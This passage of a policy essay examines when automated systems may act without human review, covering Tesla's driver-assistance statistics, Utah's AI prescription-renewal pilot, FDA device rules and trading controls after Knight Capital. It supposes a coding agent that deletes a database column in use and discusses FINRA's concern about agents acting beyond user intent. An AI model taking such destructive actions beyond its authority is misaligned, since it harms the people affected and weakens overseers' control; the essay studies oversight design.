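The comparison is weak because the two groups of miles may have very little in common. Suppose cars crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million in cities, with or without assistance. If 90 percent of assisted miles are on motorways, assisted cars crash once per 3.1 million miles. If only 20 percent of unassisted miles are on motorways, unassisted cars crash once per 1.2 million. The system appears more than two and a half times as safe, even though it prevented no crashes.

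Tesla also misses some crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla largely receives data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. Comparisons with national crash figures are therefore unreliable unless both use the same threshold. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office cited a Reuters investigation and said Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Tesla's comparisons do not establish that supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving, though the available figures do not prove that it is more dangerous.

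### From the driver's seat to the terminal

An engineer watching a coding agent is in a similar position to these drivers. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay for software practitioners, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work that agents do while a person monitors them. The pharmacy's agent may run correctly for weeks while the engineer loses practice with the database, and its one bad deletion may appear among hours of similar log entries.

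Unlike a car, software can often pause safely while it waits for an answer. The Teslas that stopped in live lanes show the danger of pausing on the road. If the agent pauses before a deletion, the pharmacy's database stays slow for another hour, so the pharmacy can require approval for the few commands that could do serious damage.

In another respect the engineer is worse off than a driver. A driver can see a lorry across the road even if the cameras miss it, but the engineer can't see the warehouse worker packing insulin. If she has only the agent's summary, she has no equivalent of the airspeed display and no way to learn that the column is in use. She needs independent evidence, such as a record of which programs have read the column.

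The same applies to alarms. FSD was supposed to detect poor camera visibility, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed it did not do so in time. An agent that flags its own doubtful commands could fail in the same way, because the false assumption that leads it to delete the column also makes the deletion look safe.

If the agent can delete forty columns in a second, even an attentive engineer can't stop it in time. Bainbridge advised automating the response to failures that fast, or not building the plant. For the pharmacy, that would mean blocking the deletions automatically or not giving the agent a login.

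## Does a good record as adviser justify letting the system act? Medicine

A system that renews prescriptions has to send them, so blocking that action is not a solution. The company running the system must decide when doctors can stop approving each renewal. The company usually assumes that a good record as adviser predicts a good record as actor.

In 2018 an American company introduced a test for diabetic eye disease that runs without a specialist's review, after a clinical trial of the test working alone. Utah plans to end advance review in its prescription pilot after doctors have checked renewals for a few hundred patients.

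### Advice and devices in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
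3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program advises a doctor to lower a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because his kidneys are failing. If it shows her the kidney result and the guideline, she can check the advice, and the program is probably exempt from FDA regulation as a device. If it shows only the new dose, she has to trust it, and the FDA can regulate it.

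FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the agency's current reading of the criteria. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Programs that support urgent decisions still count as devices, because a doctor with seconds to act cannot review the basis for a recommendation. The new guidance also treats automation bias as a factor in whether a doctor can really review the advice.

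The change lets exempt software select the action, and Onnasch and colleagues found that people become worse at taking over when automation does this. More therefore depends on the fourth criterion than before.

A doctor's duty of care also depends on her ability to review the software's advice. She must act as a reasonably competent doctor would, and using software does not lower that standard. If the program showed her a kidney result that contradicted its advice, she will struggle to defend following it. If she had no way to check the advice, it is harder to call her careless, but the FDA should have examined the product before she used it. In principle, then, either a clinician or a regulator checks for errors before they reach the patient.

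### An eye test that works without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Early treatment often prevents the blindness, but many patients never see an eye specialist in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system for use in ordinary doctors' offices. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician interprets the photographs. As with Tanzania's chest X-ray software, there may be nobody on site able to dispute the result.

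Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues reported the decisive trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and had usable results for 819. Before the trial began, they required the system to detect more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. It detected 87.2 percent and cleared 90.7 percent, so it missed about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease and unnecessarily referred about nine of every 100 without it.

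The researchers compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading centre, not with those of a doctor looking at the same photographs. The centre had wider photographs and scans showing the layers of the retina, so it could find damage that the software's photographs missed. The trial also tested the system in the kind of office that would use it, with staff who were not imaging specialists.

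The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do both. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs has no realistic way to catch the system's mistakes, so it makes little sense to blame her for them. The clinic remains responsible for tasks such as testing the right patients and passing on referrals.

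The trial also helps an insurer estimate the cost of covering a test that misses about 13 percent of cases under known conditions. Doctronic's insurer has much less evidence to base an estimate on.

### What Utah agreed to

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out Doctronic's terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once by up to a year.

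The company supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat. Its AI and the clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2 percent. The AI was working as an adviser in that study, and its task was different from renewing prescriptions. Someone with a sore throat describes a new problem, while someone renewing a heart drug may feel well and have a problem that only a blood test would reveal.

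A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
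4. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor because the case is complex, the information conflicts or there is a safety concern.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

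To make this possible, the state agreed to set aside several rules, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement:

- The licensing division will not penalise the company for unlicensed practice when its system authorises a renewal.
- It will not discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.
- It will treat the system as meeting certain telehealth duties, including taking a history, if the system follows the agreed steps.
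- The system does not have to create, keep and give each patient the medical record that a telehealth provider normally owes.

Without the protection for named prescribers, a doctor could unjustly lose her licence over a renewal she never saw, which would make her a moral crumple zone. But the protection also leaves the medical board with nobody to discipline for that renewal.

The waiver of medical records may matter more to an injured patient. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and make the logs available for review, so the evidence should exist. But the patient has no right to a copy under the telehealth rules, and may have to sue to find out what the system asked and why it approved the drug.

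The state waived none of the patient's legal remedies, so anyone harmed can still sue Doctronic, and the company has to cover claims against the state offices. But in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renews one drug every month pays $24 in six months, so he could recover at most $200, even after a week in hospital. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals.

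The agreement requires adequate financial resources but has no clause requiring insurance. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), but liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If a court enforced a $200 cap, even a policy worth millions would pay the patient no more than $200.

### When doctors stop checking first

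The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The agreement counts patients without dividing them by class of medicine, so it should settle the disagreement over the figure of 250, unless the state has amended the agreement in writing. It also requires review of every phase-two renewal, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10 percent are reviewed in that phase.

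There was also confusion about when the system began working alone. The pilot went live in December 2025 (Deseret News, 2026), and the state announced it in January. That week Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, described it as prescribing without a doctor's oversight, which was planned for later. In April the state confirmed that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went out, and Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months into the partnership.

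Unsupervised renewal therefore began no earlier than the summer of 2026, if it has begun at all. Reaching 250 patients is not enough to trigger it, because the state also requires consistent safety in phase one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Regulatory Relief Process* that it expects companies' public reports to give the current phase and the date of each move. An injured patient needs those dates to find out whether a doctor approved his renewal or only had a chance to find the mistake later.

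### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. A doctor may need to change the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer helps. They warned that patients who renew without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

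The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The officials saw no need for a suspension because a doctor was checking every renewal, and they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets. They have since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

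This was a fair answer about April, but the board was objecting to a system that would renew prescriptions by itself. The state had not yet taken that risk, because doctors were approving everything in phase one. Their approvals are no evidence that phase three will be safe.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May. It wanted a licensed clinician to remain answerable for each renewal after a meaningful review of the patient's circumstances. It also asked for records of when doctors overrode the AI, because being nominally connected to a system doesn't prove that a doctor oversees it.

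The FDA has not intervened so far and, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), has signalled that it does not plan to. Doctronic's software does not fit an exemption for software that advises professionals, because it sends approved renewals to a pharmacy and deals directly with patients. But Perrone reports that the company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If phase three goes ahead without FDA review of the product, many renewals will reach patients without a doctor having checked them, and the pharmacist would be the last professional able to stop a bad one.

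### What the doctors agreed with

In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. For the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

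A second doctor then looked at the disputed cases. The company's headline figure of 97 percent agreement is the share of renewals that either the first doctor or the second found appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out roughly like this:

- The system recommends 720 renewals, and the first doctor accepts 655 of them.
- The second doctor accepts about 43 of the remaining 65.
- Neither doctor accepts the last 22 or so.
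- The system passes 280 cases to a doctor, who considers about 87 of those referrals overly cautious.

Counting a renewal as correct when one of two doctors accepts it is a generous test. Doctors disagree about borderline cases, so the first doctor's request for more information does not prove that the AI was wrong. But that doctor would have held the prescription back, and in phase three there would usually be no doctor to do so.

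The company may also change the system because of these results. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. That would help some patients, but the doctors' record would come from a more cautious system than the one acting alone. State officials welcomed the caution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it.

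On 22 October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published later figures that Doctronic had given the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, such disagreements occurred in at least 2.2 percent of them, or more than 200 in every 10,000.

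A flag does not mean that anyone was hurt. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and doctors as minor to moderate risk. But doctors were approving every renewal at the time, so the lack of reported serious incidents reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors.

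### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the system had made no serious errors in 250 reviewed cases. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes rare mistakes can easily get through 250 cases without one. If the error rate is *p* and the number of cases is *n*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*.

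| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors possible in 10,000 unsupervised renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be much lower. But someone deciding whether to remove the doctor needs to know how high it could be, and 250 cases without a serious error are still consistent with 120 serious errors in the next 10,000. Ruling out more than ten would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

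The calculation also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble the later ones. Doctronic's list has about 190 medicines, so 250 patients renewing one medicine each would average little more than one case per medicine. The system could make dangerous mistakes with a rarely requested drug that never came up in phase one. Reviewing 250 cases in each class of medicine, as some accounts describe, would be a much better test.

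It also assumes that people will use the system in the same way once it acts alone. People gain little by tricking the system while every decision goes to a doctor, but once its approval is enough to obtain a drug, some have a reason to learn which answers lead to approval. A third-party test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, although the state's office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

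The upper bounds in the table hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch 70 percent of errors, 250 apparently clean cases provide as much evidence as 175 cases reviewed perfectly, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to 1.7 percent, or about 170 errors in 10,000 cases.

### When the doctor cannot see the error either

Reviewers can miss every error of certain kinds. For example, a man has taken metformin for years and hasn't noticed that his kidneys have recently deteriorated. He truthfully tells the system that he feels fine. The system approves the renewal, and so does a doctor who reads the same answers. The record shows that they agreed, but a blood test would have revealed that both were wrong.

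Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are in this position. The AI and the doctor could agree every time and still make 200 mistakes. Reviewing 30,000 cases would not help, because the table's bound covers only errors that a reviewer can see. The eye-disease trial avoided this problem by giving its specialists better images than the software had.

Jaiswal and colleagues raised the issue in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August. According to Nonalgorithmic, they observed that nothing in the public materials showed that the system could see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They argued that the system's rules for referring a case to a doctor have the same limit, since "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".

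The critics also objected to the accountability arrangements. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify a licensed clinician who has an insurer and answers to a board. When an automated system makes the same mistake, he faces a developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, a state agency, a pharmacy and the terms he accepted. The critics reported that those terms still capped damages, disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration.

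The reviewing doctors sometimes noticed that data was missing, though they could not see what it contained. In some of the 9 percent of renewals they questioned, they asked for laboratory results. This is a good reason to value their review, which phase three would remove. Their requests also make the 97 percent figure less reassuring, because the second doctor judged those cases on the information the AI had gathered.

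State officials accepted much of this criticism. In their May memorandum they acknowledged that recent test results matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. They defended the list of medicines by saying that it excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. But the original list was evidently less cautious than they had suggested, because in the same memorandum they proposed to require current test results for three drugs that prevent blood clots, to require a blood test for the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, and to remove the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

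They recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if a patient declined. A requirement would have excluded people with no regular doctor, about 22 percent of adults in Utah by one estimate the memorandum cites.

### The case for letting it act

Those people are central to the supporters' argument. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the system takes minutes and works at night. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, almost ten times the price of an automated renewal. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure pills, which can be more dangerous than renewing them without a new examination. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with patients not taking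 medicines as prescribed.

That total includes people who forget their pills, dislike the side effects or cannot pay, and faster renewals would help only some of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty obtaining prescriptions, but his figure includes cost. In its spring update, the state's office reported encouraging anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefits yet.

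Supporters also point out that ordinary renewals are far less careful than the reassessment the medical board described. Doctors covering for a colleague often look only briefly at each patient's recent results as they work through a queue of requests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. It would be unreasonable to demand perfection of the AI while accepting these practices from people.

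But the officials who made this comparison also explained its limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember him. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis but warns that skipping the visit means losing a chance for preventive care, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

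The biggest weakness in the supporters' argument is that the state's memorandum gives no error rate for ordinary renewals. It acknowledges that there is little national data even on how closely clinicians review them. An AI that made 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals would be an improvement if doctors make 150, but if they make only 20, it would make six times as many as the doctors it replaced.

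Utah is meanwhile widening its experiment. In October it authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah also announced outside evaluators for its health pilots. The state had begun an independent review of Doctronic using ten volunteer clinicians.

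Such reviewers could supply the missing number by taking random samples of automated and ordinary renewals, obtaining the patients' full records and recent blood tests, and judging each renewal without knowing whether it was automated. If 1.5 percent of ordinary renewals are wrong, about 1,500 renewals of each kind would usually be enough to detect an AI that is wrong twice as often.

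## Can limits set in advance replace review? Algorithmic trading

Utah's doctors can check a sample of prescription renewals, but a trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. Brokers therefore stopped approving every order long before language models existed. Regulators responded by requiring firms to set limits in advance. A person decides how much the system may risk, and a simple program blocks any order that exceeds the limit.

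Limits set in advance avoid two weaknesses of a supervising driver, who can get bored or run out of time. But they stop only the errors that someone thought to measure, and any other error may be hard to reverse because every completed trade is a contract with another party.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, SMARS, cost the firm more than $460 million. SMARS used fixed code, with no machine learning, to split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges.

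The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how the failure happened:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter told Power Peg to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
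2. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
3. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
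4. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
5. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full.
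6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had to buy back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

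When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

On average, Knight added about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second. A working $2 million limit could therefore have stopped the router in about a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions, so at that rate the loss would have been about $140,000. Even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have taken effect after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million. The pace varied during the morning, but no plausible variation would have made a human supervisor as effective as either limit.

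### Charging the firm

The SEC charged only the firm, for lacking adequate controls. It did not have to decide whether the technician was careless or which programmer should have remembered Power Peg. It dated the offence from July 2011, more than a year before the accident, so Knight would have been breaking the rule even if the technician had updated all eight servers.

The SEC called the violations wilful, which in US securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

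The Knight case is good evidence that whoever deploys a system can answer for it. Nobody at Knight intended or foresaw the trades, which is the situation that worried Matthias, yet the SEC could still hold someone responsible. The SEC also avoided making the technician a moral crumple zone.

But Knight was an easy case because it both built and ran the router. It also bore most of the damage, with a trading loss 38 times the penalty. A broker has a strong reason to set sensible limits when its own money is at risk. The pharmacy has less reason, because a wrong deletion mainly harms its customers.

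### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted the rule, known as Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- reject orders outside set limits on price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
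- restrict trading to people and accounts the broker has approved
- send its surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund whose algorithm trades through the broker cannot loosen the limits to let a large order through. The broker may hand some of the other regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. Nadella's proposal to keep controls outside the AI model follows the same principle.

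The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certification defective, although the wording was an accident and he believed that the controls complied. The rule therefore keeps a named person accountable for the limits, not for each trade.

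The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed," a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability, so a broker does not break it every time a bad order gets through. The quality of the controls depends on what the firm thinks to check. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, but they had mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders too.

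An overall cap is useful because it works even if no one predicted the cause. It would have worked just as well if the orders had come from a neural network instead of forgotten code.

### Europe's rules on testing and stopping

The European Union's counterpart, known as RTS 6, treats advising and acting differently. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) exempts an algorithm from its testing requirements if it only decides what to buy or sell and a person carries out the order manually. If an algorithm leads to orders being executed, the firm must test it away from the live market. Someone designated by senior management must authorise its release, and the firm must record who made and who approved each important change.

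Before release, the firm must also set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many trading venues it uses.

A firm may still fall under the wider rules on algorithmic trading even if a person approves each order. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can count as algorithmic if a program determines any aspect of it beyond routing the order or processing it after the trade. This could include orders that a trader approves at a price chosen by software.

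Several of the required controls would have helped Knight. The system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. That could have stopped Power Peg even if everyone had forgotten it existed. The firm must also have "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

Speed still matters, because the rules allow five seconds for an alert to appear. Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, so it could have completed about 7,400 before anyone saw a warning, and a kill switch would not have cancelled any of them.

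RTS 6 keeps some human review. In exceptional circumstances a firm may send an order that its limits have blocked, but its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. But as with any review triggered by a threshold, nobody checks a bad order that falls within the limits.

### What the law asks of advice

Brokers who give advice have a different duty, which is to recommend investments that fit the customer. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required a broker advising an ordinary investor to have a reasonable basis for believing a recommendation is in that customer's best interest. The broker has to consider the customer's finances, goals and ability to bear risk. The EU calls the corresponding duty suitability.

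Suppose a retired teacher has $20,000 that she will need next spring to repair her roof, and a program advises her to put it all into one volatile technology share. The advice is probably unsuitable, but if she follows it, her order will pass every limit in Rule 15c3-5 because it is small, the price is normal and she has the money. The limits protect the broker and the market from orders that are too large or badly priced. They do not cover whether the purchase makes sense for her.

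The duties can apply together. The EU requires a firm to recommend suitable investments when it advises a client, and to choose suitable ones when it manages her portfolio and trades without asking her each time. An automated service that chooses and buys investments for the teacher must therefore choose suitable ones and keep its orders within limits. In financial law, limits have not replaced the duty to judge what a client needs, even where nobody approves the individual trades.

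### Trades at 250 times the market price

US exchanges may cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but only if the price has moved far enough. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in just six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 percent, and Knight had to honour the rest of its trades.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether an exchange could cancel trades that no human had seen. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and by 19 April few such offers were left.

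Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. One of the sellers was B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, it used a price its programmer had set in advance, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

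The programs made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had posted on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

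Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

The judges ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. The majority reasoned that both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so the knowledge that mattered was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

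Maxime Boonen, B2C2's programmer, had included the 10-bitcoin price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The judges found no evidence that he had foreseen anything like Quoine's failure. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades.

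### The dissent, and programs that learn

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wanted to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered the answer obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since that would not have harmed any innocent third party.

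That condition can be hard to meet. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. The sales show how quickly one automated mistake can involve other people, though nobody argued that they prevented the reversal.

Mance's result seems fairer, since B2C2 would otherwise keep a windfall it had done little to earn. The majority's rule is more predictable, and it leaves the loss with the company that caused the failure and could have written a proper cancellation clause. It also upholds the parties' choice to trade without a final human check. An exchange that wants the power to reverse trades can include it in its terms, which is another kind of limit set in advance.

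The majority's reasoning is much harder to apply to a system that learns, even if that system is deterministic. A neural network can give the same output every time without anyone having chosen that output. If B2C2's software had learned from past data to ask for 10 bitcoin, Boonen would have had no reason for that price that a court could examine. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

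A court could still ask what the person running the software knew before the trade, since the majority's test covers that period. But if she knew nothing, the mistaken party would nearly always lose. Mance's test fits a learning system better because it is applied to the trade instead of the programming, but it needs a clear standard for comparison. Any trader can see that a price 250 times the market rate is wrong, but the pharmacy has nothing like a market price to check a column against.

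### Regulators on AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that AI agents might act without human approval, or beyond what the user intended or had authority to allow. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA also said firms could monitor generative AI by logging prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people regularly check for errors.

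FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says that AI agents may not be as transparent and predictable as ordinary supervision assumes. Greg Ruppert, who wrote it, invited firms to describe how they were using agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

A briefing on algorithmic trading from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, also touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the existing rules do not explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

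FINRA's worry about intention points to a weakness in the older limits. Knight's router sent a plainly abnormal number of orders. An agent that misreads a customer's message might instead send one ordinary order, at a fair price, for shares she never wanted, and a price or size limit would let it through.

### Writing limits for code and prescriptions

The table compares limits that would be easy to write for four kinds of acting system. The figures are illustrative.

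| Task | Easy limit | Error it stops | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | No position above $2 million | A router that keeps buying | A small but unsuitable investment |
| Shopping | No purchase above $200 | An accidental $5,000 order | The wrong $150 item |
| Prescribing | Only listed drugs, at the existing dose | A tenfold overdose | A familiar drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing |
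| Coding | Changes to one table an hour | Deletions from forty tables | One deletion that leads to warm insulin |

In trading, the size of a position is a reasonable guide to how much the firm could lose. Software has no such measure. Changing one character can do more damage than adding a thousand lines, and the deletion that made the pharmacy's customer ill was nearly the smallest possible.

A ban on all deletions is easy to write, but it would stop an agent deployed to remove obsolete columns from doing its task. The pharmacy could instead use a second AI to block "harmful" deletions, but that model would also have to distinguish harmful deletions from safe ones and might make the same mistake as the first.

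Prescribing has the same problem as investment advice, because whether a drug is suitable depends on the patient. Requiring a blood test, as Utah's officials proposed for chlorthalidone, turns part of that judgement into a limit, because a computer can check for a recent result within a set range. But someone first has to know which test matters for which drug, and a patient may have a problem that no rule covers.

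The pharmacy could similarly use a record of which programs read each column to block the deletion of any column read in the past 30 days. This limit would have saved the insulin without anyone reviewing the command. It would not protect a column that only the annual tax report uses, because the agent could delete it once 30 days had passed since the report last ran.

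## Can the error be traced to someone? Coding agents with commit rights

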